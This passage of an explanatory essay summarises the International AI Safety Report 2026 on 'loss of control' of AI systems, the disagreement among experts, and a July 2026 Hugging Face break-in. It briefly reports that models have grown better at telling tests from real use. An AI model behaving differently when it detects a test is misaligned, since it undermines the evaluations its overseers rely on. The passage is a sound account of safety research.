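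The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, is more cautious than any of these stories. It uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own for longer. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable.

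The report describes wide disagreement among experts, some of whom think loss of control is implausible while others think it likely, and it doesn't settle on a probability. Much of the disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how much access people will give them. The scenarios depend on assumptions about the same three questions.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened after the report, and is closer to the scenarios than anything its authors had seen. But it was over within days, so it wasn't a loss of control as the report defines it.
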